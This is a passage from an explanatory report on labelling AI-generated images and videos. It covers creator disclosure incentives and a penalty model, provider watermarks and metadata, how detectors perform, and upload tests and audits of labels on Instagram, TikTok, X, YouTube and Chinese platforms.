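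*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes such a case from interviews with two creators and four viewers. One creator, who made finance and economics posts for Instagram, used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit the page. The creator hadn't disclosed these edits because they seemed too minor to count as AI use, and for fear that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past it. After discussing how people could misuse such edits, the creator reconsidered whether they should be exempt from disclosure.

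### What creators lose by declaring

The fear has some support from the two 2026 studies of falling engagement that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, by Carney, Riveros and Tully and by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. But in other experiments that LeeYouk cites, labels that only state that AI made something had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it.

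Data from the platforms show no general penalty for labelling. AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos in June 2025, and no relevant correlation between labels and reach in its later study. Kuipers did find statistically significant differences, but in a dataset of 12,000 videos even tiny differences can be significant. Labelled videos had slightly fewer likes per view on both platforms, with effect sizes of 0.04 on YouTube and 0.03 on TikTok, where anything under 0.1 counts as negligible. The only effect above that threshold, at 0.11, was that TikToks labelled by their creators tended to have more views.

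These comparisons can't show how the same video would have done without its label. Creators decide which videos to declare, and they are most likely to leave the label off when they expect it to hurt a video. The labeled videos may therefore be the ones a label would hurt least. Most YouTube viewers would also never have seen the label, which appeared on the player in only 25 of the 6,039 Shorts and otherwise sat in the expanded description. YouTube has since moved the label for photorealistic videos to a much more visible place, so the old data are of little use for judging how much it hurts videos today.

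Some creators, though, seem to expect disclosure to reduce a video's reach. AI Forensics found videos whose creators had removed the AI hashtags for a day and then put them back, possibly to keep the disclosure from affecting how the videos spread.

### How large a penalty has to be

If labels really do harm creators, the penalty a platform needs for undeclared posts depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a label reduces a post's reach by 10%, and the platform catches one undeclared post in three. The penalty then has to exceed 30% of the post's reach for the expected loss from not declaring to exceed 10%. "Penalty" here covers everything the creator loses when caught, including the effect of a label that the platform adds.

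TikTok's detection rate in 2025 was far below one in three. It had labelled 347 of the 14,574 undeclared posts in the August study, or one in 42. If a label still reduced a post's reach by 10%, the penalty for not declaring would have to exceed 420% of that reach. Deleting the post removes only 100%, so at such a low detection rate a platform can deter creators from not declaring only by penalising the whole account.

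Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, develop this reasoning into a formal model. They compare two regimes. In the first, creators have no duty to disclose, and the platform labels whatever AI content it detects. In the second, creators must declare AI content and face a penalty if the platform catches them hiding it. Under this second regime, each creator has three options:

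| Choice | Creator's payoff |
|---|---|
| Make the content without AI | (1 − r) − c |
| Use AI and declare it | (1 − r)fv − δc |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc |

A human-made post is worth 1 and costs *c* to produce, while an AI-made post is worth *v* and costs a fraction *δ* of *c*. The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue. If viewers see an AI label, they value the post at a fraction *f* of its worth, and *f* varies by creator because some audiences mind AI more than others. The platform detects AI with probability *β*. A creator it catches pays a penalty *p* and loses trust, which reduces the value of the post by a further factor *k*.

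Comparing the last two rows gives the penalty at which honesty starts to pay:

p > v[(1 − β) − f(1 − βk)] / β

In the earlier example, *v* = 1, *f* = 0.9 and *β* = 1/3. If viewers don't hold the concealment against the creator (*k* = 1), the platform has to impose a penalty of more than 20% on top of the 10% lost to the label, which again makes 30%. But if their reaction takes a further fifth off the post's value (*k* = 0.8), the platform's penalty needs to exceed only 2%.

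This makes the wording of the label important. TikTok's labels show whether the creator or the platform applied them, so viewers can at least see when a creator didn't declare AI use. In Kuipers's data, YouTube's labels didn't show who had applied them, so viewers couldn't tell whether the creator had declared it.

### When a duty to declare helps or backfires

Wu and colleagues conclude that requiring disclosure earns the platform more only if AI content is moderately valuable and the cost savings from AI are also moderate.

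For their figures, they assume 60% detection, a *k* of 0.8, a 30% commission, and a production cost of half the value of a human-made post. Suppose also that AI halves this cost and produces equally good content. If the platform relies on detection alone, the formulas imply that about 60% of creators use AI and that unlabelled AI posts make up about 24% of all posts. If it requires disclosure, a penalty worth 11% of the value of a human-made post is enough to stop all concealment. The share of creators who use AI then falls to about 36%, because those whose audiences dislike AI go back to making their own content, and the platform's revenue rises by about 5%.

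Creators as a group earn less under the duty, both in this example and in general. Those with sceptical audiences lose the savings from AI, and the others have all their AI posts labelled instead of only those the platform detects.

When AI content becomes much better than human work, the rule lowers average quality by discouraging creators from using the better tool. With the same example values, a platform that cares only about revenue would drop the rule once AI content was worth about 1.36 times as much as human-made content. If it had to keep the rule, it would tolerate some concealment once that ratio passed 1.3 and set the penalty to zero above roughly 1.9. When AI content is this much better, improving detection reduces the platform's revenue, because it attaches costly labels to more of its most valuable posts.

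The size of these effects depends on how strongly viewers dislike labels. Wu and colleagues let *f* range evenly from 0 to 1, so an AI label removes half of a post's value on average. They argue that their results hold for any distribution in which audiences vary. But nothing in the TikTok and YouTube data suggests a loss anywhere near 50%. If the typical loss is closer to 5% or 10%, a duty to declare would drive far fewer creators away from AI, and modest penalties would be enough to enforce it.

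The model also leaves out the harm that labels are supposed to prevent. Its viewers like or dislike AI content, but a fake video never leads them to drive into a flood or change their vote. In every case that Wu and colleagues consider, requiring disclosure reduces how much unlabeled AI content viewers see. A regulator who counts the harm from deception would therefore keep the requirement, and insist on penalties for breaking it, well after both had stopped being profitable for a platform.

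## Whether providers mark their output and the marks survive

A provider's mark can make up for a missing declaration, but in 2025 most image generators didn't add one. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used tools. They asked each tool for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they searched the files, the documentation and any available code for machine-readable marks. They found marks in the output of 19 tools (38%), five of which marked only some of their pictures.

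Marking depended heavily on whose model a tool used:

| Type of tool | Tested | Marked at least some pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the company's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Connects to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Runs a model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 10 | 2 |
| Doesn't name the model behind it | 15 | 3 |

Tools that used another developer's model mostly left their images unmarked, even when that developer marked images made on its own site. Most developers added the mark after the model had generated the image, so companies that connected to the model directly often had to add their own.

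Many of the marks were also easy to lose. Twelve tools wrote metadata, but only five of them signed it as Content Credentials. Eight used an invisible watermark, including Google's Gemini, which also wrote metadata. The survey may have missed some watermarks, because the researchers could find detectors for only two kinds.

### What had changed by late 2026

In their September 2026 upload test, Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 15 of 17 files (88%). Luma was the only one of the ten tools that added none. That share is not comparable with the earlier 38%, because all ten tools run on models built by the company that offers them or by its corporate group. Eight of the ten tools of that type already marked pictures in 2025.

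The marks themselves have improved more clearly. Five companies were in both studies, and four of them had strengthened the marks on their pictures:

| Tool | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Content Credentials | Content Credentials and SynthID |
| Gemini | Plain metadata and a watermark | Content Credentials and SynthID |
| Grok | Plain metadata | Content Credentials |
| Runway | Content Credentials | Content Credentials and SynthID |
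| Adobe Firefly | Content Credentials | Content Credentials |

Google's SynthID watermark was in three of the nine pictures but only one of the eight videos, a Gemini video. OpenAI's video had only Content Credentials. Some of the other files may have contained watermarks that the researchers' four checking tools couldn't read. Meta, for example, has its own watermark, Content Seal, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a site run by the European Broadcasting Union.

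The three files from Kling AI and HappyHorse had the "AIGC" metadata field that China's national standard prescribes. The researchers work at universities in the Netherlands and Switzerland, so China's marking rule already seems to affect files made for users in Europe. But C2PA's verification site couldn't read these marks, and a platform that checks only for Content Credentials will miss them.

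Text marking started later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (November 2025) found that Google watermarked text and that Anthropic apparently didn't. OpenAI had developed a method but held it back, partly because it feared the watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers. Uuk reports that when Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, it said other companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would introduce their own.

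It is less clear how much the small apps have improved. They were the least likely to mark their output in 2025, and the September test included none that use another company's model. EU regulators may also find many of them hard to reach. Of the 40 tools in the 2025 survey that weren't on Hugging Face, only three came from providers based in an EU country.

### What ordinary handling does to marks

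A picture often reaches a social media feed as a screenshot, a cropped copy or a file that a messaging app has compressed. Each type of mark reacts differently:

| What happens to the file | Plain metadata | Content Credentials | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies it unchanged | Survives | Survive | Survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Lost | Usually survives |
| An app compresses or converts it | Survives only if the app copies it across | Stay valid only if the app updates and re-signs them | Usually survives unless the compression is heavy |
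| Someone crops it | Depends on the editing software | Stay valid only if the software updates and re-signs them | Usually survives light cropping |
| Someone photographs it on a screen | Lost | Lost | May be lost |

A signature therefore doesn't help Content Credentials survive, since a screenshot removes a signed record as easily as an unsigned one.

In an October 2025 paper, Google DeepMind researchers tested how well SynthID-O, a version of the company's image watermark for partner companies, survives worst-case alterations. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the detector recognised 99.72% of marked pictures and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method recognised 83.37% of marked pictures.

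Watermark detectors have performed less well in tests outside the laboratory. EBU Spotlight found that SynthID's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture. It also cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that the watermark should withstand common edits but might not survive heavy cropping. But people often crop pictures, for example to fit a wide one into a vertical feed.

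Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their September posts from the platforms and checked the files again. Most of the original marks were gone, but marks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could read had survived. The sample is very small, since only four of the files originally had SynthID, but the result fits what engineers expect of watermarks. It also suggests that OpenAI's video, which had no SynthID, could lose its only known mark the first time someone posts it.

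### Deliberate removal and forgery

Metadata has no protection against deliberate removal, though the signature on Content Credentials makes them much harder to forge. Watermarks are harder to remove, but removal is still possible. EBU Spotlight reports that internet users have made tools said to remove SynthID, though this is weak evidence that the tools work. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) cites research in which simple edits prevented detection of SynthID's text watermark. Forgers can also make a real picture look watermarked, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks*.

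No single figure can sum up how robust watermarks are. *Watermarking Without Standards* says researchers have no common test for deliberate attacks, and policy documents that call for robust watermarks set no numerical threshold. Each developer can choose which alterations to test its own watermark against, so DeepMind's 99.72% can't be compared directly with a figure from Meta or Adobe. EU officials were still drafting common standards for marks and for connecting detectors on 2 December 2026, when the EU's marking duty began to cover older systems, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

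### Models that people can run without marking

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. If a separate program adds the mark after the model has made a picture, whoever runs the model can leave that program out. Someone who builds a small app around a downloaded model may leave it out only because they never thought about marks.

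The 2025 survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues shows how easily watermarking can be left out. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which developed many of the most popular open image models, used a freely available watermarking program with some of their models. But the survey found no watermark in many of the apps that relied on these companies' models. The researchers also tried five of the most downloaded image models through the test window on Hugging Face, and none marked its output.

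Developers could make the mark harder to leave out by training the model to produce watermarked pictures, as in the Stable Signature technique. Users would then have to remove the watermark rather than skip the step that adds it. This could also improve marking in many apps at once, because many use models from a handful of developers. But it wouldn't change the models without watermarking that people have already downloaded, and a skilled user could still try to alter a new model so that it stops watermarking its pictures.

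The EU's rules don't require developers who publish only a model to mark its output. That duty falls on the companies that build apps around the model. According to the survey, this could burden small app makers more than the well-funded companies whose models they use.

Even California's rule for sites that host models, which begins in 2027, will have limited reach. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that people everywhere will be able to get open models that don't watermark their output, even if some countries require marks. As models get smaller, they also become easier to run at home.

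### The detectors that AI companies offer

A surviving watermark is useful only to someone with a working detector. EU and California rules on detection took effect on 2 August 2026. Soon afterwards, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen companies whose tools had enough monthly users to fall under California's law at the time. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, TikTok and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs.

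Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the thirteen companies apparently had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every test image from the company's own AI tool. The investigation included 243 tests.

Perfect identification is a strict standard, since a detector that misses one picture in fifty fails it. But these companies know exactly how their own marks work, so their detectors had an easy task. Not every provider without a detector broke the law. The EU gave existing systems until December to comply, and since September California has let providers direct users to another company's tool.

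#### Why separate detectors weaken marking

Most of the detectors that EBU Spotlight reviewed in summer 2026 could read only their own company's marks. If Meta's detector finds no mark in a suspicious picture of a flood, the picture may still come from Google, Midjourney or a model on somebody's laptop. A person who doesn't know this could easily take the negative result as proof that the flood is real.

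The detectors also accepted different files. OpenAI's took pictures and audio but not video, so journalists tried checking screenshots from videos. Meta's didn't accept videos larger than 50 megabytes, and TikTok's didn't accept pictures larger than 20 megabytes. OpenAI's detector also couldn't identify output made before the company started adding watermarks.

A platform could send every upload to every detector, but then the false alarms would add up. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked files and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* detectors flags a genuine video is

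1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine videos, a platform using one detector would get 1,000 false alarms per million genuine videos. If it used 103, one for each organisation that had signed the provider section of the EU's Code by mid-November, it would wrongly flag about 98,000, or nearly 10%. The Code includes the option of a public "signpost" in the file, which would largely avoid this problem by showing the platform which detector to use.

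False alarms seem to happen. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had identified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong, although a person can use an AI editing feature without realising it.

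#### Sharing one watermark

Companies can also solve the problem by using the same watermark. On 6 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. A single query checks pictures, video or sound for SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Apple will follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). By May, Google alone had marked more than 100 billion images and videos.

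The website's terms ban bulk checks by software, as Rijo reports, so a platform that wants to check every upload for SynthID needs another form of access. Meta and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, have their own watermarks, so a shared SynthID detector still can't identify much of the AI content made with their tools. Sharing SynthID also concentrates the risk, since anyone who found a reliable way to remove it could use that method on the output of every company that relies on it.

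### Whether imperfect marks are good enough

Supporters of provider marking can accept these weaknesses and reply that most uploaders never try to remove a mark. Many people post AI content to amuse their friends or attract followers, and have no reason to study watermarks. On this view, a mark is still worthwhile even if a determined forger can defeat it.

Some uploaders leave providers' marks in place. Of the 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified in their August 2026 sample, 31 had a visible sign of AI use in the picture itself. In 14 of these, the only sign was the small Gemini mark in the corner, which the uploaders could have cropped out. Invisible marks should be even safer from people who don't know they are there.

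The growth of automatic labels also indicates that many posts arrive with a readable signal. Creators had applied nearly all of TikTok's AI labels in 2025, but in the August 2026 sample they had applied only 37% of TikTok's and 42% of Instagram's. The samples differ, and some automatic labels come from the platforms' own tools, but the platforms say the rest rely on marks.

The other 110 posts had no visible sign, but their uploaders didn't necessarily remove one. In the 2025 survey, only nine of the 50 tools put a visible mark on their pictures, and five of those nine let users turn it off, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

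The reply is weaker on accidental loss. A person who takes a screenshot of an AI picture isn't trying to hide anything, but the screenshot loses the Content Credentials all the same. Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Imagine that providers mark 900 of every 1,000 AI videos, that 5% of uploaders deliberately remove the mark, and that ordinary handling destroys 60% of metadata marks but only 5% of watermarks:

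| Situation | AI videos that arrive with a readable mark |
|---|---|
| Metadata only | 342 |
| Metadata only, and nobody removes it deliberately | 360 |
| Watermark, with the same 5% removing it | 812 |

Stopping every deliberate removal would add only 18 marked videos, while switching from metadata to a watermark would add 470. The reply is therefore right that tampering is a small part of the problem, but its argument holds only for marks that survive ordinary, honest handling of files. At least for ordinary use, the lack of watermarks in most of the September videos is more worrying than the existence of removal tools.

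The 45 videos from which people deliberately removed the mark may still do more harm than the rest. Someone who wants viewers to believe in an attack that never happened has a reason to remove the mark or to choose a model that never adds one. A better watermark or a shared detector will not help with videos from such a model.

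## Whether platforms find the marks and show labels

Researchers use two methods to check whether platforms read providers' marks and show labels. In an upload test, they post pictures and videos they have generated with AI, so they know every post should have a label, and count how many do. In an audit, they examine other people's posts, which are closer to what users see, but they have to judge by eye which ones were made with AI.

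### Upload tests from October 2025 to September 2026

Indicator published the first large upload test in October 2025. Over three weeks, it put up 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, which is hard to blame on technical difficulty because each company controls both the generator and the platform. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve over time.

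The same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with one video made in Sora, OpenAI's video app. The journalists confirmed that the file had Content Credentials with the words "Created using Generative AI", then posted it with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything. Its notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI, and viewers had to click into the description to see it.

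One video is too little evidence to tell how often a platform fails. TikTok and LinkedIn did break a commitment, because they had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October. Whether content was labelled depended on the AI tool, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

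The most varied test is the one that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran on 21 September 2026. They posted 17 files from ten AI tools on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them on YouTube, which doesn't accept image uploads. After 24 hours, 36 of the 59 uploads had a label (61%). Grouping the uploads by the kind of mark in the file shows large differences:

| Mark in the file | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube | Total |
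|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials (CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI, Runway) | 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 3 of 5 | 28 of 38 |
| China's "AIGC" field (Kling AI, HappyHorse) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 11 |
| Plain metadata (Meta AI) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | No upload | 2 of 3 |
| No machine-readable mark (Luma) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| All uploads | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 36 of 59 |

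Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%). They missed about one in three, even though these files should be among the easiest to label, because each had a machine-readable mark and nobody had edited, cropped or forwarded it.

Each platform labelled everything from its own company's AI tools. Instagram labelled the Meta AI image, YouTube the Gemini video, X both Grok files, and TikTok both files from CapCut, a video editor owned by its parent company. That is six out of six, compared with 30 of 53 uploads (57%) from other tools. In October 2025, Google and Meta had failed to recognise their own output, but this didn't happen again in this small sample.

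### Why a marked file ends up without a label

#### The platform doesn't read that kind of mark

An analysis by IPTC, the body behind the photo-metadata standard, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score in March 2026 for different reasons. Google's and OpenAI's tools wrote Content Credentials, while Meta AI used the plain metadata field. LinkedIn read only Content Credentials, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Instagram seemed to read the plain field but not Content Credentials.

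IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of metadata into every file. This would take them little effort, and a platform that reads only one kind could still recognise the content as AI-generated.

In September, platforms labeled four of the 11 uploads that carried China's metadata field, the lowest rate for any machine-readable mark. Even those four labels may not have come from the field. Every platform except X labeled HappyHorse's video, but only TikTok labeled Kling AI's, although both files had the same "AI-generated" value. Both videos also had a visible watermark, and the platforms may have reacted to that or to something else in the picture.

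#### The platform reads the standard but misses another company's version

In March, Pinterest checked for both kinds of metadata but recognised only OpenAI's Content Credentials, not Google's. According to IPTC, the two companies used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest's software couldn't interpret Google's more complex statements. A platform that supports the standard can therefore still fail to read a file that complies with it.

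Something similar may have happened in September. TikTok labelled the files from Grok and Gemini but not those from OpenAI or Runway, although C2PA's public verification site could read the credentials in all of them. X labelled all the files from those four companies but not those from Adobe or CapCut. X doesn't disclose its detection methods, so outsiders can't tell whether its software failed to read the credentials or ignored them.

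#### The mark disappears on the way

Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it on another platform was enough to strip the metadata that many services rely on. Cropping a file also prevented a label. Such losses might explain part of the difference between devices in the March test.

The platforms then remove many of the remaining marks. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test stripped the Content Credentials from the video. Almost a year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted marked files, and most of those marks also disappeared.

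A platform that strips the marks from a file can still label it, but the stripping can prevent a label at the next upload. Instagram labelled the OpenAI video, for example, but a copy saved from Instagram may reach TikTok without any mark that TikTok can read.

A platform can largely solve this by writing its own label into the file. TikTok consistently did so in the September test, both as plain metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube added Content Credentials to some downloads, while Instagram and X mostly added nothing. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on election risks already recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it, and TikTok's practice shows that this is feasible.

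#### The platform reads the mark but viewers don't see a label

When a post has no label, outsiders can't tell whether the platform failed to detect the mark or detected it and didn't show a label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and is a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A company might use it to rank posts or count AI content.

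Other labels are hard to find. In August 2026, TikTok and X showed all their AI labels directly on the post. Of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, Instagram showed only 60% on the post and YouTube 82%, and both put the rest in the post's description. Instagram's labels in the description read "Likely made with AI".

This also affects the results of the September upload test, which distinguish seven of the 36 labels from the others, six on Instagram and one on YouTube. Instagram and YouTube are the two platforms that hide some labels, so these seven were probably visible only in the description. If so, a viewer scrolling past would have seen a label on 29 of the 59 uploads (49%). On Instagram, the count would fall from 14 of 17 to eight.

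### Deepfakes in ordinary feeds

Upload tests use fresh files, but people also post clips that they have edited, copied from elsewhere or made with tools that add no mark. To measure how much of this material is labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts and 20 search words to collect posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. Fifteen of the words, including "war", "storm", "police", "migrants" and "trump", concerned topics that could pose the systemic risks covered by the EU's Digital Services Act. The other five were AI terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". The researchers kept 10,722 posts after removing duplicates, older posts and posts with several pictures.

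They then drew a random subsample of 500 posts, with 100 from the risk topics and 25 from the AI terms on each platform. Three of the researchers coded the posts. They first decided whether someone had generated or manipulated the visuals, using a strict standard in which they answered yes only if they saw clear signs. They then applied the European Commission's four conditions for a deepfake. To judge whether a post could fool somebody, they used a lenient standard, imagining a viewer with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed.

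Of the 500 posts, 177 were wholly or partly synthetic, including infographics and illustrations, and 75 met all four conditions for a deepfake. Of those 75 deepfakes, 43 were on the risk topics. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had an AI label from the platform's system, apparently including labels that creators had switched on themselves.

Much of the unlabelled material was widely viewed. Among the deepfakes with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views and the average was 8 million, so a few must have been viewed far more than the rest. The researchers found fabricated war footage and many AI depictions of politicians. Two to four weeks later, 71 of the 75 deepfakes were still online.

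Labels were more common on posts that the researchers found by searching for AI terms. Creators who write "madewithai" in a caption may also be more likely to use the label switch or to leave providers' marks in place, or platforms' systems may take such words into account. Between 20% and 50% of AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts on the risk topics had a label, depending on the platform.

Visible signs in the pictures added little, because 25 of the 31 posts that had one already had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption.

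#### Labels in the full dataset

The researchers didn't inspect the remaining posts for signs of AI, but they did record their labels:

| | Risk-topic posts with an AI label | AI-term posts with an AI label | Labels applied by creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 42% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 37% |
| X | 1% | 18% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | Unknown |

These percentages are shares of all posts, including genuine ones, so they don't measure how much of the AI content is labeled. X's 1% could mean that X labels very little, that its users post less AI content on these topics, or both.

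#### How far the audit's numbers reach

The main result is based on only 43 deepfakes, so even if they were a random sample of all deepfakes on these topics, the true share with a label could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 48%. Rijsbosch and colleagues stress that their figures aren't platform-wide rates. They chose the keywords, new accounts may see different recommendations from established ones, and the platforms differ in what people upload and in which label data outsiders can collect. They also caution that the upload test used few files and a single account, and that neither test assesses whether a platform complies with the law.

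The coding is uncertain too. In the main round, two coders working independently agreed on whether a post was a deepfake for 84% of the posts, and settled the rest by discussion. They probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts had a platform label even though the coders saw no clear signs of AI in them. Either the platforms had information that the coders lacked, such as a mark in the original file, or the labels were wrong.

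The audit also leaves out posts that platforms had already removed. A company that deletes dangerous deepfakes quickly would get no credit for it.

#### Comparing the audit with the upload test

Comparing the two results gives a rough idea of where labels go missing. In the upload test, platforms labelled 65% of the files with a machine-readable mark. If they labelled marked files at the same rate among the 43 deepfakes, and applied all 14 labels themselves, then about half of the deepfakes had a readable mark when uploaded. If creators applied 40% of the labels, roughly their share in the full dataset, the proportion with a readable mark would be closer to 30%.

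On these assumptions, if platforms had read every mark, the share of these deepfakes with a label would have risen from 33% to between 43% and 50%, including those labeled because of creators' declarations. The samples are small, and the calculation ignores labels from classifiers. Still, it suggests that at least half of these deepfakes would have no label even if platforms read every mark, because they have no mark by the time they reach the platform.

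### Whether labelling improved between 2025 and 2026

The headline figures rose from 33% in October 2025 to 61% in September 2026, but the tests differed, so this doesn't mean that labelling almost doubled. The September test left out LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had done best in March, and added X. It also used a single prompt, and ten tools rather than mainly the large American ones. More files from Luma would have lowered the score, and more from Gemini, which every platform recognised, would have raised it.

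Indicator's two tests are easier to compare because it posted AI content on the same five platforms both times. Four of the platforms labelled a larger share in March than in October. Part of this increase was due to an AI provider, since Indicator found that Google had begun to add Content Credentials more consistently.

The clearest change is on Instagram. In March it labelled 14% of the test images and apparently ignored Content Credentials, but in September it labelled all 11 files that had them. The September result is similar for the companies in Indicator's March test (Google, Meta and OpenAI), with labels on all five of their files. A platform's software usually treats files with the same kind of mark alike, so even with only five files, Instagram very probably started to read Content Credentials between the two tests. TikTok may have started to read plain metadata, since it labelled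 Meta AI's image in September after failing to recognise Meta's plain metadata in March.

YouTube's handling of OpenAI videos has not improved steadily. It disclosed the Sora video in October 2025, labelled all the OpenAI content in Indicator's March test, and then missed the OpenAI video in September. The September video came from OpenAI's tool for developers rather than its consumer app, which may have made a difference.

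The audits of other people's posts are even harder to compare. In 2025, AI Forensics found labels or disclosures on about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results. The 33% from August 2026 covers only deepfakes on risky topics, across four platforms, and excludes disclosures in captions. Among all the AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts in the 2026 subsample, 58% had a disclosure, counting visible signs in the picture. Because the definitions differ, these figures don't show whether disclosure became more or less common.

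The share of labeled posts also rises with upload date in the full 2026 dataset, and on YouTube it jumps for posts from the third quarter of 2026. YouTube had introduced its own detection system in May, so better detection is a plausible cause. But a growing volume of AI videos would produce the same curve even if the platform caught a constant share of them.

Platforms could answer much of this question by publishing their own data. The Digital Services Act requires them to report moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for AI labels on the four platforms. Only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown of decisions about synthetic media, and 99.97% of those decisions were removals or demotions. The data that platforms officially provide to researchers also omits AI labels, so the team had to scrape the posts.

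All these figures are slightly out of date. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that X showed advertisers new automatic labels in November. The labels, which are still under development, will explain how someone used AI in a post and why X's system flagged it. Creators could use the explanation to contest a label, and X could train the system on their responses. Nobody has yet published a test of these labels or of Instagram's stricter rules from 2 December.

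### What is known about Chinese platforms

Chinese law gives platforms the most detailed instructions on how to check for AI content, but nobody appears to have published a comparable independent audit of Douyin, WeChat, Xiaohongshu or Weibo since the labelling rules took effect in September 2025. The available evidence consists of individual observations and of figures from the authorities and the companies.

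The February 2026 ChinaTalk newsletter article *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* reports that unlabeled AI videos are abundant on Chinese social media. Many show ancient towns and landscapes that look real to a casual viewer. The writer's mother sometimes forwards such clips and asks whether the writer has been there. Other videos combine a real hill or building with clouds that move in an obviously artificial way.

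The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) reports much the same four months later. In early June, after another enforcement campaign had begun, its author still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat's video channels and on Xiaohongshu (Rednote). Neither writer drew a sample or counted how many AI videos did have a label, so their observations show that Chinese platforms miss some obvious cases, but not what share they miss.

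Screenshots, conversion and editing remove China's metadata too, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer tools that remove visible watermarks. Only Chinese AI companies have to write the metadata that Chinese platforms look for, but clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are popular on Chinese social media, according to ChinaTalk. A platform that checks only for that metadata will miss these clips, just as Western platforms missed most of the files from Kling AI and HappyHorse in September.

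Platforms can't rely on classifiers to catch the rest. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors recognised 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images with AI edits in one part. The real hill with artificial clouds would therefore be one of the harder cases. The study also describes writers and digital artists complaining that platforms wrongly flagged their own work as AI.

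The Cyberspace Administration of China said in February that it had removed more than 540,000 pieces of illicit AI content from Douyin, WeChat and Weibo. OCPL mentions a campaign that cleared 960,000 items in two months, not all of them AI content, while people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. Xiaohongshu says it dealt with nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts between January and April. These figures don't measure coverage, because none comes with an estimate of how much unlabelled AI content remained online.

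Incentives seem to differ between platforms. OCPL argues that Xiaohongshu does more than the state requires because automated accounts threaten the human contact its community depends on, whereas a platform that earns money from traffic may tolerate more AI content. ChinaTalk adds that no company in this competitive market wants to be the strictest.

The regulator's guidance on detection is vague and not binding. Uploading files from Chinese AI tools could at least show whether platforms read the national metadata field.

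## Who can be penalised and what wrong labels cost

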